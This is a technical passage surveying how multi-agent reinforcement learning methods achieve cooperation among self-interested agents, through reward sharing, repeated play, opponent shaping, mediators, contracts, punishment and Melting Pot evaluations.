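The common reward beat individual rewards in every environment, including the four not shown. The reason is clearest in Coins. When an agent takes a coin of its partner's colour, it gains 1 and the partner loses 2, so at a ratio of ρ the coin is worth 1 − 2ρ to the agent. That is 1 with individual rewards (ρ = 0), 0.5 at ρ = 0.25 and 0 at ρ = 0.5, where the total return reaches its maximum.

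More sharing was not always better. In Cleanup, the total reward was much higher at a ratio of 0.5 than with the common reward, although results at 0.5 varied a lot between runs. Guo and colleagues suggest that keeping some individual reward makes it easier for agents to tell which of their actions led to reward. This credit assignment problem remained under the common reward, even though the common reward had removed the conflict between agents. Agents using the best ratio cleaned about as many water tiles as agents with the common reward (107 against 110), so they probably did better at harvesting.

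Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, built a platform around the same kind of comparison. The paper is a preprint, and its authors created the platform that it evaluates. Each agent repeatedly chooses how much to cooperate, and the environment computes its payoff πᵢ. The researcher then selects one of three rewards:

- private: πᵢ
- integrated: πᵢ + Σ Dᵢⱼ πⱼ, summed over the other agents (some environments add a further term)
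- cooperative: the average of all the payoffs.

Dᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i puts on agent j's payoff, and it can differ from Dⱼᵢ. For an environment based on the joint venture in which Samsung and Sony made LCD panels, Pant and Yu set Sony's weight on Samsung's payoff at 0.86 and Samsung's weight on Sony's at 0.64. If two agents with these weights played the donation game, giving would change the reward of the agent with weight 0.86 by −5 + 0.86 × 7, or about +1, and the other agent's reward by about −0.5. The first would give and the second would keep, so the agent with the larger weight would end up with a payoff of −5.

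Pant and Yu trained 16 algorithms in 20 environments under all three rewards, with at least seven random seeds each, mainly to see whether the reward changes which algorithm looks best. In an environment modelled on Apple's App Store, the best independent learner beat the best centrally trained method by 8.1% under the private reward, but lost to it by 1.7% under the integrated reward and 3.5% under the cooperative one. They report that the leader changed between private and integrated rewards in 11 of the 20 environments. One passage of the preprint describes the leaders the other way round, so the direction needs checking against the released data. If the ranking depends on the reward, an algorithm's success with team rewards is a poor guide to how it will do with self-interested agents.

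Pant and Yu also calculate what share of the integrated return agents lose when they switch to the private reward. The median share is about 60% in the collective-action environments. Some of this difference may come from how the return is counted, rather than from agents caring about their partners. Suppose n agents each earn x and do not change their behaviour. If the integrated return counts everyone's payoffs in full, it is nx, while the private return is x, so the share lost is 1 − 1/n. The share grows in roughly this way with the number of agents in these environments. Only a comparison of the original payoffs under all three rewards could show that the agents treat one another better.

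Pant and Yu say that several algorithms achieve cooperation above the selfish equilibrium under the private reward, which would be a result about self-interested agents. But their main evidence for this "implicit cooperation" comes from an algorithm trained on the integrated reward, which already includes the partners' payoffs.

### Unconditional and conditional cooperation

Ivanov and colleagues divide this research by what counts as a solution. Unconditional cooperation means maximizing social welfare, whatever the others do. Conditional cooperation must also be an equilibrium under the agents' own rewards. Two agents that always give in the donation game achieve the highest total, but each could gain 5 by keeping. If they play tit-for-tat instead, they get the same total, and neither gains by keeping if the game is likely to continue for long enough.

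They object to calling the first pair's success a solution to the problem of cooperation between self-interested agents. That problem exists because each agent has interests of its own, and a researcher who blends those interests has removed the problem before the agents could solve it. Ivanov and colleagues compare the result to a team whose members receive separate rewards but work towards a common average. For them, cooperation means something only if it follows from agents' decisions in their own interests, so it has to be an equilibrium. (Their own method adds a mediator to which agents can choose to hand over their decisions.)

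The objection depends on which rewards define the equilibrium. Agents trained on the sum of the payoffs are in equilibrium with respect to that sum, so in this sense they are self-interested, and their interest is the total payoff. One could therefore defend inequity aversion or a 90° target as a description of the agents' actual interests. This defence works for the agents, but the original payoffs still matter if they represent money, time or anything else that somebody wants.

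Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is not always clear. An added reward could represent a third party's payment to the agent for cooperating, which would leave the agent's own interests unchanged. Unlike a researcher adding points to a training reward, the third party would have to fund this payment, so it makes sense to ask how small it could be. None of the reward-altering papers they reviewed addresses this question. In a single round of the donation game, a third party that rewarded each gift would have to pay at least 5 per gift. If both players gave, it would pay at least 10 to increase their joint payoff from the game by 4.

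### One owner or several

The objection is much weaker when one person or organization owns all the agents. A company with a fleet of warehouse robots doesn't mind which robot delivers a parcel. If one robot loses time so that another can save more, the company gains, and no one has a reason to undo the arrangement. The individual payoffs only measure the work, so the company can choose whatever rewards produce the best total. Ivanov and colleagues themselves describe maximizing social welfare as a relevant problem in its own right.

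Social welfare is the right target for such an owner, provided the payoffs add up to what the owner values. But it need not be the reward the agents are trained on. In Cleanup, an owner who wanted as many apples as possible would have done better with a ratio of 0.5 than with the common reward. A single owner also doesn't need to worry that one agent does all the cleaning, unless the unequal work itself causes a problem, such as wear on one robot.

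Kim and Sycara mention a similar case, in which traffic-signal controllers each reduce congestion at their own intersection at the expense of the wider network. If one city runs all the signals, it can train each controller to reduce total delay across the network. But if the intersections lie on the border between two cities, and each city answers only to its own drivers, a city's controller trained on total delay may delay that city's drivers to benefit the other's, which gives the city a reason to retrain it.

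The reply therefore doesn't apply when agents act for different principals, because a designer can rewrite the agents' rewards but not their principals' interests. Ivanov and colleagues illustrate this with an auction. If an auctioneer asked the bidders what an item was worth to them and gave it free to whoever named the highest figure, the bidders would have no reason to answer truthfully.

Principals who choose which agent to deploy can therefore face the original dilemma again, like the two companies in the donation game. If different companies owned the two AgA agents in the public goods game, either could gain by replacing its agent with one that contributes nothing, and the training gives neither company a reason not to.

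Having a single developer supply both agents doesn't help. The developer controls the training, but the gains and losses belong to its customers, who can change their agent's instructions or buy a different agent. The customers could agree to use only agents trained on the total reward and let an inspector check, but then the inspection and the penalty for cheating would sustain the cooperation, and an experiment without them would not have tested that cooperation.

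## Methods that leave each agent's own reward in place

In a single round of the donation game, giving is never in an agent's own interest. If it were, the two companies could deploy purely self-interested agents and still earn 2 each. Researchers have therefore looked to repeated play, where a partner can respond to what an agent did earlier, and to new rules that let agents commit themselves, pay each other or punish each other.

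### Repeated rounds

Suppose that after every round of the donation game there is a probability δ of another. Both players follow the same rule, which is to give until the partner keeps once, and to keep in every round after that. A player that goes on giving can expect

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

A player that stops giving gets 7 in that round and 0 from then on. Giving is at least as good if 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 7, which means δ ≥ 5/7, or about 0.71. At that threshold the game lasts 3.5 rounds on average. The threat is credible because keeping is each player's best response once it expects the other to keep.

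Tit-for-tat has the same threshold. A player that keeps once and then goes back to giving gains 5 immediately and loses the partner's gift of 7 in the next round, if there is one. It therefore gains nothing by deviating if 7δ ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 5/7. This fraction is also the weight an agent must put on its partner's reward before giving becomes dominant, because in both cases a benefit of 7 has to make up for the 5 the giver loses. Here the benefit is the partner's gift in return.

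This kind of cooperation needs no payments or enforcer, only that each player can see what the other did. But repetition adds good equilibria without removing the bad one, since two players that always keep are in equilibrium at any δ. The players also must not know which round is the last. If they do, both keep in that round, so neither has anything to lose by keeping in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

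### Why independent learners usually miss it

Reinforcement learners can be patient enough for this equilibrium and still not find it, because a new partner doesn't reciprocate yet. Their discount factor γ plays the same role as δ, and researchers often set it to 0.95 or 0.99, well above 5/7.

Let r be the increase in a partner's probability of giving after it has received a gift. A gift lowers the giver's reward by 5 and raises its expected reward in the next round by 7r, so giving is worthwhile only if δr ≥ 5/7. At a discount factor of δ = 0.95, r must be at least 0.75. Partners that act at random have an r of about 0, and even with a partner that returns half of all gifts, an agent gets more reward by keeping. Both agents therefore learn to keep, and neither then receives the gifts it would need to learn to reciprocate.

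To escape, both agents would have to start reciprocating reliably at about the same time, much as the agents stuck at 7 in the climbing game would have to switch actions together. Independent learning makes this harder because each agent accounts for the 5 it loses by returning a gift, but not for the gift's effect on what its partner will learn.

### Shaping how the partner learns

Opponent shaping adds that effect to the calculation. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced the best-known version in 2018, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their returns. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂) fastest, with θ₂ held fixed. A LOLA agent instead tries to raise

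V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂),

its own return after the partner has taken one learning step of size η. That step depends on θ₁, so the agent can choose its own policy partly for what the partner will learn from it.

This makes no difference in a single round of the donation game, because giving costs the partner 5 whatever agent 1 does, so agent 1 can't influence the partner's learning step. In the repeated game it can. If δ is 0.9 and r is now the strength with which agent 1 returns gifts, each gift changes the partner's return by 6.3r − 5. When r is 0.5, the partner loses 1.85 per gift and learns to keep. When r is 0.9, it gains 0.67 per gift and learns to give, and each gift is worth 7 to agent 1. A LOLA agent therefore has a selfish reason to reciprocate, and Ivanov and colleagues note that it can learn tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

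They also note that LOLA works only for two players, needs to know how the environment changes from state to state, and assumes that the opponent learns by simple gradient steps. It also needs access to the opponent's parameters, though an agent can estimate them from behaviour if it accepts somewhat worse performance. Agents from rival companies are unlikely to have any of this information.

A further problem, which Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) describe in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, is that LOLA models its partner as an ordinary learner, so two agents that both use LOLA each model the other incorrectly. A later group of methods avoids modelling the partner's update. A "meta-learner" plays through many of its partner's updates, treats them as one long game and learns by trial and error how to steer them. The roles must stay fixed, with the partner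 learning quickly and naively while the meta-learner changes slowly.

Shaping a partner also does not guarantee a fair equilibrium, because an agent may use its influence to take more than an equal share.

### Cooperation from a mixed pool of partners

Weis and colleagues argue that agents can learn to cooperate without these mechanisms if they train with sufficiently varied partners. Their agents play a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. In each round, both agents get 1 if they both cooperate and 0 if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets −1. This is a donation game in which the donor gives up 1 and the recipient gains 2, so the threshold for δ is only 1/2.

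A learning agent plays half its games with another learning agent and half with a fixed strategy drawn at random. Each fixed strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent is not told which kind of partner it has and must infer this from the moves so far, using a small recurrent neural network.

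The researchers tried advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard algorithm that each agent used independently to raise its own return, and their own method, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI). A PPI agent first trains a network to predict the next action, observation and reward, using 200,000 games between random fixed strategies. When it plays, it uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds for each possible action and shifts its choice towards the action with the higher simulated return. In each of 30 phases, it collects 20,000 more games and retrains the network on all the games collected so far.

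With the mixed pool, both kinds of agent converged to cooperation, with results averaged over 10 random seeds. The researchers then ran two ablations, experiments that each take away one ingredient. In the first, they told the agent who its partner was, giving it a fixed strategy's exact probabilities or a marker for another learner. In the second, they removed the fixed strategies from the pool. Agents converged to mutual defection in both. (For PPI, the second ablation also changed the pretraining games, but A2C has no pretraining and it defected too.)

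The first ablation is the more surprising one because it gives the agents more information. But an agent that knows it faces a learner can use a separate policy for that case, so it no longer needs to adapt to its partner during the game. Weis and colleagues think cooperation comes from this adaptation. Their explanation involves extortion, a kind of strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012.

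The donation game shows how extortion works. Suppose an extorter returns 80% of gifts and never gives after its partner has kept, and the game is likely to go on for a long time. A partner that always gives earns 0.8 × 7 − 5 = 0.6 a round, more than the 0 it would earn by always keeping. The extorter earns 7 − 0.8 × 5 = 3. A partner that adapts to whatever earns it the most will therefore give every time, even though the extorter earns more.

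Weis and colleagues tested their explanation one step at a time:

1. They trained a PPI agent only against fixed strategies. It learned to identify its partner during a game and settle on the best response.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, using its tendency to adapt to obtain a larger share of the reward.
3. They trained two such extorters against each other. Each one's pressure pushed the other towards cooperating, first within a game and then, as the networks learned from those games, from one game to the next.

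In the mixed pool, the fixed strategies force the agents to keep adapting, which exposes them to extortion by other learners, and mutual extortion turns into cooperation. Partway through training, the agents did try to extort their partners at the start of a game and cooperated more later. They mostly defected against fixed strategies that didn't behave like tit-for-tat, so their cooperation depends on a partner that responds.

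The last step is less reliable with A2C, where pairs of extorters moved towards cooperation at first but some later went back to defecting, depending on the seed. The evidence for the full causal chain therefore comes mainly from PPI, although agents trained with either method cooperated in the mixed pool.

The experiment shows that training produced cooperation, but it doesn't prove that this cooperation is a Nash equilibrium. In a game of exactly 100 rounds it can't be one, since either agent could raise its reward by 1 by defecting in the last round. Weis and colleagues say that 100 rounds are enough to approximate an endless game for networks this small, but this may not hold for a network that can count the rounds. They prove that PPI agents have "predictive equilibria", in which no agent can improve its predictions of the games that their joint behaviour produces. An agent could predict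 those games perfectly and still be able to get more reward by acting differently.

Still, the agents are fully self-interested. Each one maximizes its own payoff, has its own network and sees only the moves and its own rewards. No agent transfers reward to another, and no outside authority is involved. It is not yet known whether the result extends beyond one small two-player game. Weis and colleagues expect it to extend to large language models, which also adapt to what they read and train on varied behaviour, but they didn't test any such models.

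### Mediators

A mediator, a program that acts for any agent that chooses to commit to it, makes cooperation possible even in a single round. In the donation game, committing becomes a third action alongside giving and keeping. In the version by Ivanov and colleagues, the mediator gives on behalf of both players if both commit, and keeps on behalf of a player that commits alone.

| | Player 2 keeps | Player 2 gives | Player 2 commits |
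|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 keeps** | 0, 0 | 7, −5 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 gives** | −5, 7 | 2, 2 | −5, 7 |
| **Player 1 commits** | 0, 0 | 7, −5 | 2, 2 |

Committing is weakly dominant for player 1, which means that it is never worse than another action and sometimes better. It earns the same as keeping if player 2 keeps (0) or gives (7), and more if player 2 commits (2 against 0). It earns more than giving whatever player 2 does. The same holds for player 2, so both committing is an equilibrium. Both keeping is also an equilibrium, because a player that switches to committing alone still gets 0.

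Trained agents found the better equilibrium. Without a mediator, they gave less than 1% of the time. With a mediator that learned alongside them to maximize the total payoff of the agents who had committed to it, they committed about 96% of the time. The mediator gave on an agent's behalf with a probability of 98% when both agents had committed and about 1% when only one had.

With more players, a mediator this simple encourages free-riding. Ivanov and colleagues use a public goods game with three players. Each has one unit to contribute, and the total contributed is doubled and split equally among all three. If two players commit and the mediator contributes for them, each gains 1/3, while the player outside gains 4/3. Joining would bring the outsider only 1, so it stays out. The mediator can remove this incentive by contributing for a coalition of two only 75% of the time, which lowers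 the outsider's expected gain to exactly 1, the same as it would get by joining.

The researchers trained a mediator with added constraints, so that an agent should not gain by refusing to join or by leaving. For a coalition of two, the mediator learned to contribute 77% of the time, close to the calculated 75%. On a scale where 1 is the best possible reward, agents averaged 0.89 with this mediator and 0.65 with the unconstrained one. With ten players, the averages were 0.83 and 0.005.

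Respecting each agent's interests can lower the joint payoff. In another of their games, the largest joint payoff is 5, but it leaves the second player with nothing. An unconstrained mediator chose that outcome, so the second player stopped committing and both players defected. The constrained mediator mixed that outcome with mutual cooperation and achieved a joint payoff of about 4.35. The researchers calculated that 4.5 is the highest possible joint payoff that still gives the second player a reason to commit.

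No agent gives up reward to fund the mediator in these games, but someone has to build it and the agents have to trust it. It must also control the actions of the agents that commit, because if they could commit and then keep anyway, they would face the original dilemma again. The evidence on equilibrium is stronger than for most learning methods. Ivanov and colleagues worked out the equilibria of the one-round games by hand, and the trained agents came close to them. Their paper also cites a 2009 proof by Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz that in every symmetric game, some mediator makes the outcome with the highest total reward an equilibrium.

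The constrained mediator's results also depend on how long agents commit. In a ten-turn public goods game with three players, it achieved 0.48 of the best reward when agents could leave after any turn, and 0.99 when they committed for the whole game.

### Contracts and payments between agents

Agents can also pay one another to cooperate. Suppose both players of the donation game sign a contract under which whoever receives a gift pays the giver 6. Giving now changes a player's payoff by −5 + 6 = 1, whatever the other does, so giving is dominant. If both give, the payments cancel and each earns 2. With any payment between 5 and 7, a single gift leaves both the giver and the receiver better off. Because the receiver pays, the players don't need a third party to fund the payments.

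The contract works only if it can be enforced. A player that could accept a gift and then refuse to pay would do so, and a partner that expected this wouldn't give. Both players must also be able to verify that a gift was made, which is easy here but hard in a game like Harvest, where players cooperate by leaving apples unpicked.

Phillip Christoffersen and colleagues brought formal contracts, in which one agent offers to pay the others, into multi-agent reinforcement learning in 2023. According to Ivanov and colleagues, the algorithm from Christoffersen's group learns how much to pay, but must be told what the payment is for. Learning both remained an open problem at the time.

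Other methods let every agent hand out rewards. In Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents (LIO, 2020), each agent learns a function that rewards the others according to their actions, which it must be able to observe. In Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange (MATE, 2022), agents acknowledge each other's cooperation with tokens of a fixed value.

Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) show in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* why a fixed token value x is fragile. By their formula, x must be at least 5 in the donation game. If every payoff were ten times larger, the dilemma would be the same, but x would have to be at least 50. When both players cooperate, the tokens add 2x to each player's reward without being deducted from anyone's payoff. If the tokens were money, with x at 5, someone would have to supply 20 to obtain a joint gain of 4.

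Their own method, DRIVE, replaces the fixed token with a difference in rewards. An agent that has just done at least as well as it expected reports its latest reward to its neighbours. A neighbour subtracts that figure from its own average reward and sends back the difference. The first agent adds the difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it. Suppose player 1 has been keeping while player 2 gives, so that player 1 reports 7 and player 2's average is −5. The difference is −12. Player 1 ends up with −5 and player 2 with 7, so the two have swapped payoffs:

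| | Partner gives | Partner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent gives** | 2 | 7 |
| **Agent keeps** | −5 | 0 |

Giving now earns 7 more in both columns. Altmann and colleagues prove that this swap makes cooperation dominant in any two-player prisoner's dilemma, and that it still works if all payoffs rise or fall together. The swap takes reward from the exploiter without changing the total.

However, the full swap happens only if the victim's average has fallen to −5, so the penalty for a single defection can be very small. If player 1 keeps once after 99 rounds of mutual giving, player 2's average is still 1.93. Player 1's adjusted reward is then 7 + (1.93 − 7) = 1.93, only 0.07 less than it would have received by giving.

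The proof also assumes that agents follow the protocol. A defector that never reports its reward avoids the adjustment and, according to the researchers' table for this case, receives the full temptation payoff. In the donation game, an agent that keeps and stays silent still earns 7 instead of 2. Altmann and colleagues argue that such a defector gains no stable advantage because it gives up the benefits of mutual adjustment, but in this game those benefits are zero when both players give. Cooperation is an equilibrium only if something forces agents to report their rewards truthfully. The researchers acknowledge the reliance on truthful communication as a limitation.

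DRIVE adjusts the reward used for training. If the agents' owners settle the same amounts in real money, each agent still maximizes its owner's payoff. Otherwise, DRIVE has changed the agents' interests in the same way as the reward formulas in the previous section.

In experiments with 20 runs for each method, DRIVE and MATE did about equally well as long as rewards stayed the same. In the two-player version of Coins, agents trained with either method cooperated more than those trained with LOLA or a successor to it, although the figures for those two came from earlier papers. The researchers then changed the scale of the rewards during training in four different ways. DRIVE was barely affected by three of them and recovered quickly from dips under the fourth, in which rewards sometimes shrank almost to zero. MATE got worse in every case except one. All the DRIVE agents followed the protocol,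 so the experiments didn't test how it would perform with agents that were free to ignore it.

### Punishment

A fine can deter defection without a contract, but the agent that imposes it usually loses some of its own reward. Tang, Kong and colleagues try to limit this loss in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026). Each agent first trains a network to predict which action by another agent would reduce its own reward most. If the other agent's actual action ranks high enough in that prediction, it counts as a defection, and more severe defections receive larger fines. The punisher also tracks whether defections have become rarer, and punishes less often if they haven't.

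Tang and colleagues analyse a public goods game with five players, each with one unit to contribute and a multiplier of 3. A contribution returns 3/5 to the contributor, so contributing lowers its reward by 0.4. If the other four players each fine a free rider f, an agent's reward from contributing exceeds its reward from free riding by 4f − 0.4, which is positive when f is above 0.1. In their experiments, all the agents contributed when the fine was at least 0.3, at every punishment cost they tried up to 1.4. With a fine of 0.2, all the agents contributed only if the punishment cost was no more than 0.4.

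This argument shows that an agent gains by contributing if the others punish, but not that it gains by punishing. In the main experiment, a full fine reduced the rewards of both the free rider and the punisher by 0.7, while one free rider reduced each other player's reward by only 0.6. Punishing is therefore worthwhile only if it changes the free rider's later behaviour. Even then, each player would do better to leave it to the others, since three fines add up to 2.1, far more than the 0.4 that the free rider gains by not contributing. Tang and colleagues describe punishment as a second-order form of altruism. Their agents can't learn to stop punishing, even though stopping would spare them the loss, because a built-in rule determines when they punish. Contributing is in each agent's interest given that rule, but an owner might do better with an agent that contributes and never punishes.

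The researchers also tested the method in four more complex games, with five seeds each. In a foraging game with twelve agents, some can pick forbidden berries worth 4, which permanently cuts the value of everyone else's berries from 3 to 1. Of the methods tested, only the fines stopped this. Several of the other methods gave agents punishment as an ordinary action, but most of these agents never learned to use it effectively, as one would expect if punishing doesn't benefit the punisher. The reported totals count only rewards from the game itself, so they leave out whatever the agents spent on fines.

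Most of the benefit came from identifying defections correctly. In Coins, the total reward was 24.6 with the trained prediction network and 0.01 with a random one. Punishing every defection, instead of adapting how often to punish, made almost no difference when the agents played one another, because they soon stopped defecting. The adaptive rule mattered against a partner programmed always to defect, which the agents gradually stopped punishing. Stopping keeps them from losing reward on punishment that doesn't work, but it also means that a patient agent could gain by continuing to defect until the punishment ends.

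## How to test cooperation against selfish and unfamiliar partners

A high collective return shows that agents do well together, but not what one of them would do if its partner stopped cooperating, because no agent stops in a successful run. To find out, a researcher has to pair the agent with a different partner.

### Ten rounds of the donation game

If one pair of agents always gives and another pair plays tit-for-tat, all four agents give in every round. Over ten rounds, each earns 20, so the two pairs produce identical graphs of giving and total payoff. The difference between the strategies appears only when a newcomer replaces one agent in each pair.

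| Remaining agent | Newcomer | Newcomer's payoff | Remaining agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives | Always gives | 20 | 20 |
| Always gives | Always keeps | 70 | −50 |
| Tit-for-tat | Always gives | 20 | 20 |
| Tit-for-tat | Always keeps | 7 | −5 |
| Tit-for-tat | Gives nine times, then keeps | 25 | 13 |

The last row shows the best reply to tit-for-tat for a newcomer that knows which round is last. Each gift in the first nine rounds lowers the newcomer's payoff by 5 and brings back 7 in the next round, while a gift in the tenth brings back nothing.

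Two tit-for-tat players are not in equilibrium in a game of exactly ten rounds, although neither can gain more than 5 by deviating. Against an agent that always gives, a player who defects in every round earns an extra 50. If the game instead continues after each round with probability 0.9, it still lasts ten rounds on average. The players then have no incentive to deviate from tit-for-tat, because 0.9 is above the threshold of 5/7, but a player who always defects against an agent that always gives still earns an extra 50 on average. Readers of such a result should therefore check whether the agents could tell when the game would end.

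### Retraining one agent

In a larger game nobody can list the possible deviations by hand, but a learning algorithm can search for them:

1. Train the agents as usual. Then measure each agent's average return in the game's own payoffs, whatever reward the training used.
2. Freeze all the agents except one. The frozen agents can still react during an episode, as tit-for-tat does, but they no longer learn.
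3. Retrain the remaining agent to maximize its own payoff and nothing else.
4. Report its gain from deviating, which is its new return minus its old one.
5. Report the loss to the others, which is how far the frozen agents' returns fell.
6. Repeat this for each role in the game, with several learning algorithms, starting points and random seeds, and report the largest gain. Measure that gain again on new episodes, because the best of many noisy results is probably partly luck.

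When an agent gains by changing its action, checking whether the other agents lose helps to distinguish exploitation from unfinished learning. In the climbing game, where both agents share one reward, an agent that switches from right to centre while its partner plays bottom raises that reward from 5 to 6, which shows only that the pair could have played better. But in the two-player public goods game, if one of the fully contributing AgA agents stops contributing, it gains 0.25 and its partner loses 0.75, so the original agents were cooperating against their own interests.

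Freezing the partners also limits what the test can show. Agents that keep learning after deployment might find a defence against a persistent exploiter, and the test would then overstate the exploiter's long-run gain. A partner might also manipulate them by steering their learning, which a test with frozen agents can't detect.

### Why a small gain is only a lower bound

The best possible policy does at least as well as the one retraining finds. Apart from measurement noise, the measured gain therefore can't exceed the largest possible gain, but it can be much smaller.

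In the ten-round game, a test can miss a gain. Suppose the retrained agent can learn only a single probability p of giving, which it uses in every round. Against tit-for-tat it earns 7 + 13p on average, so it learns to give every time, and the researcher measures a gain of zero. An agent that can see the round number can learn to keep in the last round and gain 5.

This happened with *Melting Pot*, a suite of multi-agent tests. Its developers estimate the best achievable score by training "exploiters", agents that learn to maximize their own return directly against a fixed set of bots. In one game, a repeated version of rock, paper, scissors, players first collect the items they will use. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) report in *Melting Pot 2.0* that an exploiter trained with a standard actor-critic algorithm did no better than random play in five scenarios of this game. They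 then trained another exploiter with a different algorithm, OPRE, and it achieved strong results. If they had used only the standard algorithm, they could easily have concluded that the bots had no weakness to exploit.

A large gain is therefore much stronger evidence than a small one, because a single learner that gains 50 proves that the incentive to defect exists, while ten learners that gain nothing may all lack the same ability needed to exploit their partners. Researchers can make a null result more convincing by running the same learners against partners with a known weakness, such as agents that always give. If the learners don't exploit that weakness, their failure against the tested agents is only weak evidence that those agents are hard to exploit.

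### Melting Pot and unfamiliar partners

The retrained agent has had a long time to adapt to its specific partners. Most partners an agent meets will simply have unfamiliar habits. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) designed the Melting Pot suite to test agents with such partners. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, they compare the problem to that of a self-driving car manufacturer that doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority.

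Each test, called a scenario, combines a substrate with a particular background population. The substrate is the game, including its map, rules and rewards. The background population is a set of bots that the developers have already trained. The agents under test, called the focal population, may train in the substrate as much as their designers like, but they don't meet the bots until the test, and they don't learn during it.

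The developers gave many of the bots specific habits by rewarding them for particular events in the game, and sometimes used simple code to combine several trained behaviours. One bot in Cleanup, for example, cleans only when other players are cleaning, so an agent that never cleans will see it stop.

In resident mode, the focal agents outnumber the bots, which tests whether their way of cooperating still works when a few strangers are present. In visitor mode, the bots are the majority, and a focal agent often has to recognize and follow their conventions. The 2021 version also had a universalization mode, in which copies of one policy filled every place. In a game about running chemical reactions, OPRE agents did well with their training partners but badly in this mode, because some had learned a specialized role that depended on others filling the remaining roles.

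The main score is the focal per-capita return, which is the average return of the focal agents, excluding the bots. Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms, each with individual rewards and in a "prosocial" version that maximized the group's average reward. The prosocial agents did worse overall. In Stag Hunt, two of the prosocial versions roughly matched their selfish counterparts in training but scored much closer to random play in the test scenarios. They had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. In Cleanup, however, only the prosocial agents learned to score significantly better than random.

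Melting Pot 2.0 expanded the suite from about 85 scenarios to over 250, with more than 50 substrates, and added games in which players have different roles. The prosocial agents again did worse overall, but this time they were among the best in Stag Hunt. The ranking of the three algorithms also changed. Agapiou and colleagues attribute this mainly to a reward-rescaling technique they had added to two of the algorithms. They describe their results as a rough guide to what standard methods achieve, so we can't tell from either set of rankings whether a shared reward makes agents more or less robust.

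Normalized scores can also be misleading. A score of 0 represents the worst agent's return, and 1 represents the best agent's. In Coins, all the tested algorithms appeared to do well because the random agent had a large negative return. But when the researchers watched the agents play, they found that none had learned to cooperate.

### A high score can come from exploiting the bots

The focal per-capita return measures how well the tested agents do for themselves. Suppose an agent plays ten rounds of the donation game with a bot drawn from a pool where a third of the bots always give, a third play tit-for-tat and a third always keep.

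| Tested agent | Its average payoff | Average payoff of the bots |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives | −3.3 | 36.7 |
| Tit-for-tat | 11.7 | 15.7 |
| Always keeps | 25.7 | −18.3 |

The constant defector has the highest score, although its partners do worst. If nine tenths of the bots played tit-for-tat and the rest always kept, tit-for-tat would come first with 17.5 and the constant defector last with 6.3. A score like this therefore depends heavily on which bots the designers chose.

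Leibo and colleagues recommend also reporting the average return of the background population. By that measure, the prosocial agents were better partners on average. The exceptions included the cooking games, where these agents hadn't learned the task well enough to help anyone.

In a public contest in 2023 that counted only the focal return, the winning entry used hand-written rules instead of learning. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that 23 teams submitted agents for four of the games, and that the organizers tested them in 51 scenarios the teams hadn't seen. Eight teams beat the best published baseline. The winning entry's designers wrote a separate set of rules for each game, including a way to tell fellow focal agents from bots.

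The organizers had defined cooperative intelligence as achieving one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare. But they found that the bots often did badly alongside teams with high focal returns, especially when those teams used hand-written rules. In one video, two focal agents remove the only bot from the game and then share its territory. The focal agents cooperate with each other but harm an outsider, and this raises the contest score. The organizers concluded that they should have used several measures of welfare.

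The contest organizers had labelled each scenario with the social abilities it seemed to require, such as reciprocity or following a convention. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a statistical model to estimate how likely each entry was to have each of seven abilities, and how well it did when a scenario required none of them. The high-scoring entries stood out mainly for how well they did when none of these abilities was required. Some lower-scoring entries had higher estimates for reciprocity and convention following than some of the leaders.

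These estimates are less certain than the scores themselves. Few scenarios required some of the abilities, and the researchers kept only labels that went with lower scores, on the assumption that a real demand makes a scenario harder. Still, their results and the bots' poor returns both suggest that a high rank in the contest was weak evidence of cooperation. (The organizers planned a successor, *The Concordia Contest*, for language-model agents.)

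A paper can also use Melting Pot without testing agents on strangers. *CoDreamer* (2024) introduces a method that lets agents communicate, and tests it on four of the games. The researchers replaced the individual rewards with their sum and left out the scenarios with unfamiliar bots. They disclose this, but a reader who sees only the benchmark's name could mistake a result about a shared-reward team for one about self-interested agents and strangers. *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) instead uses Cleanup, Harvest and a repeated prisoner's dilemma from the suite to check whether game characters behave consistently with their assigned personalities.

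### When cooperators prefer different outcomes

The games so far have had one obvious way to cooperate, such as giving in every round. Many real negotiations have several, and each side prefers a different one. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021) calls such games bargaining problems. Formally, they have several Pareto-optimal equilibria, in each of which nobody can do better without someone else doing worse, and the principals disagree about which is best.

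Their simplest example is an uneven version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to attend a concert together but have different tastes. Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a working draft from March 2021, use these payoffs:

| | Player 2: Bach | Player 2: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

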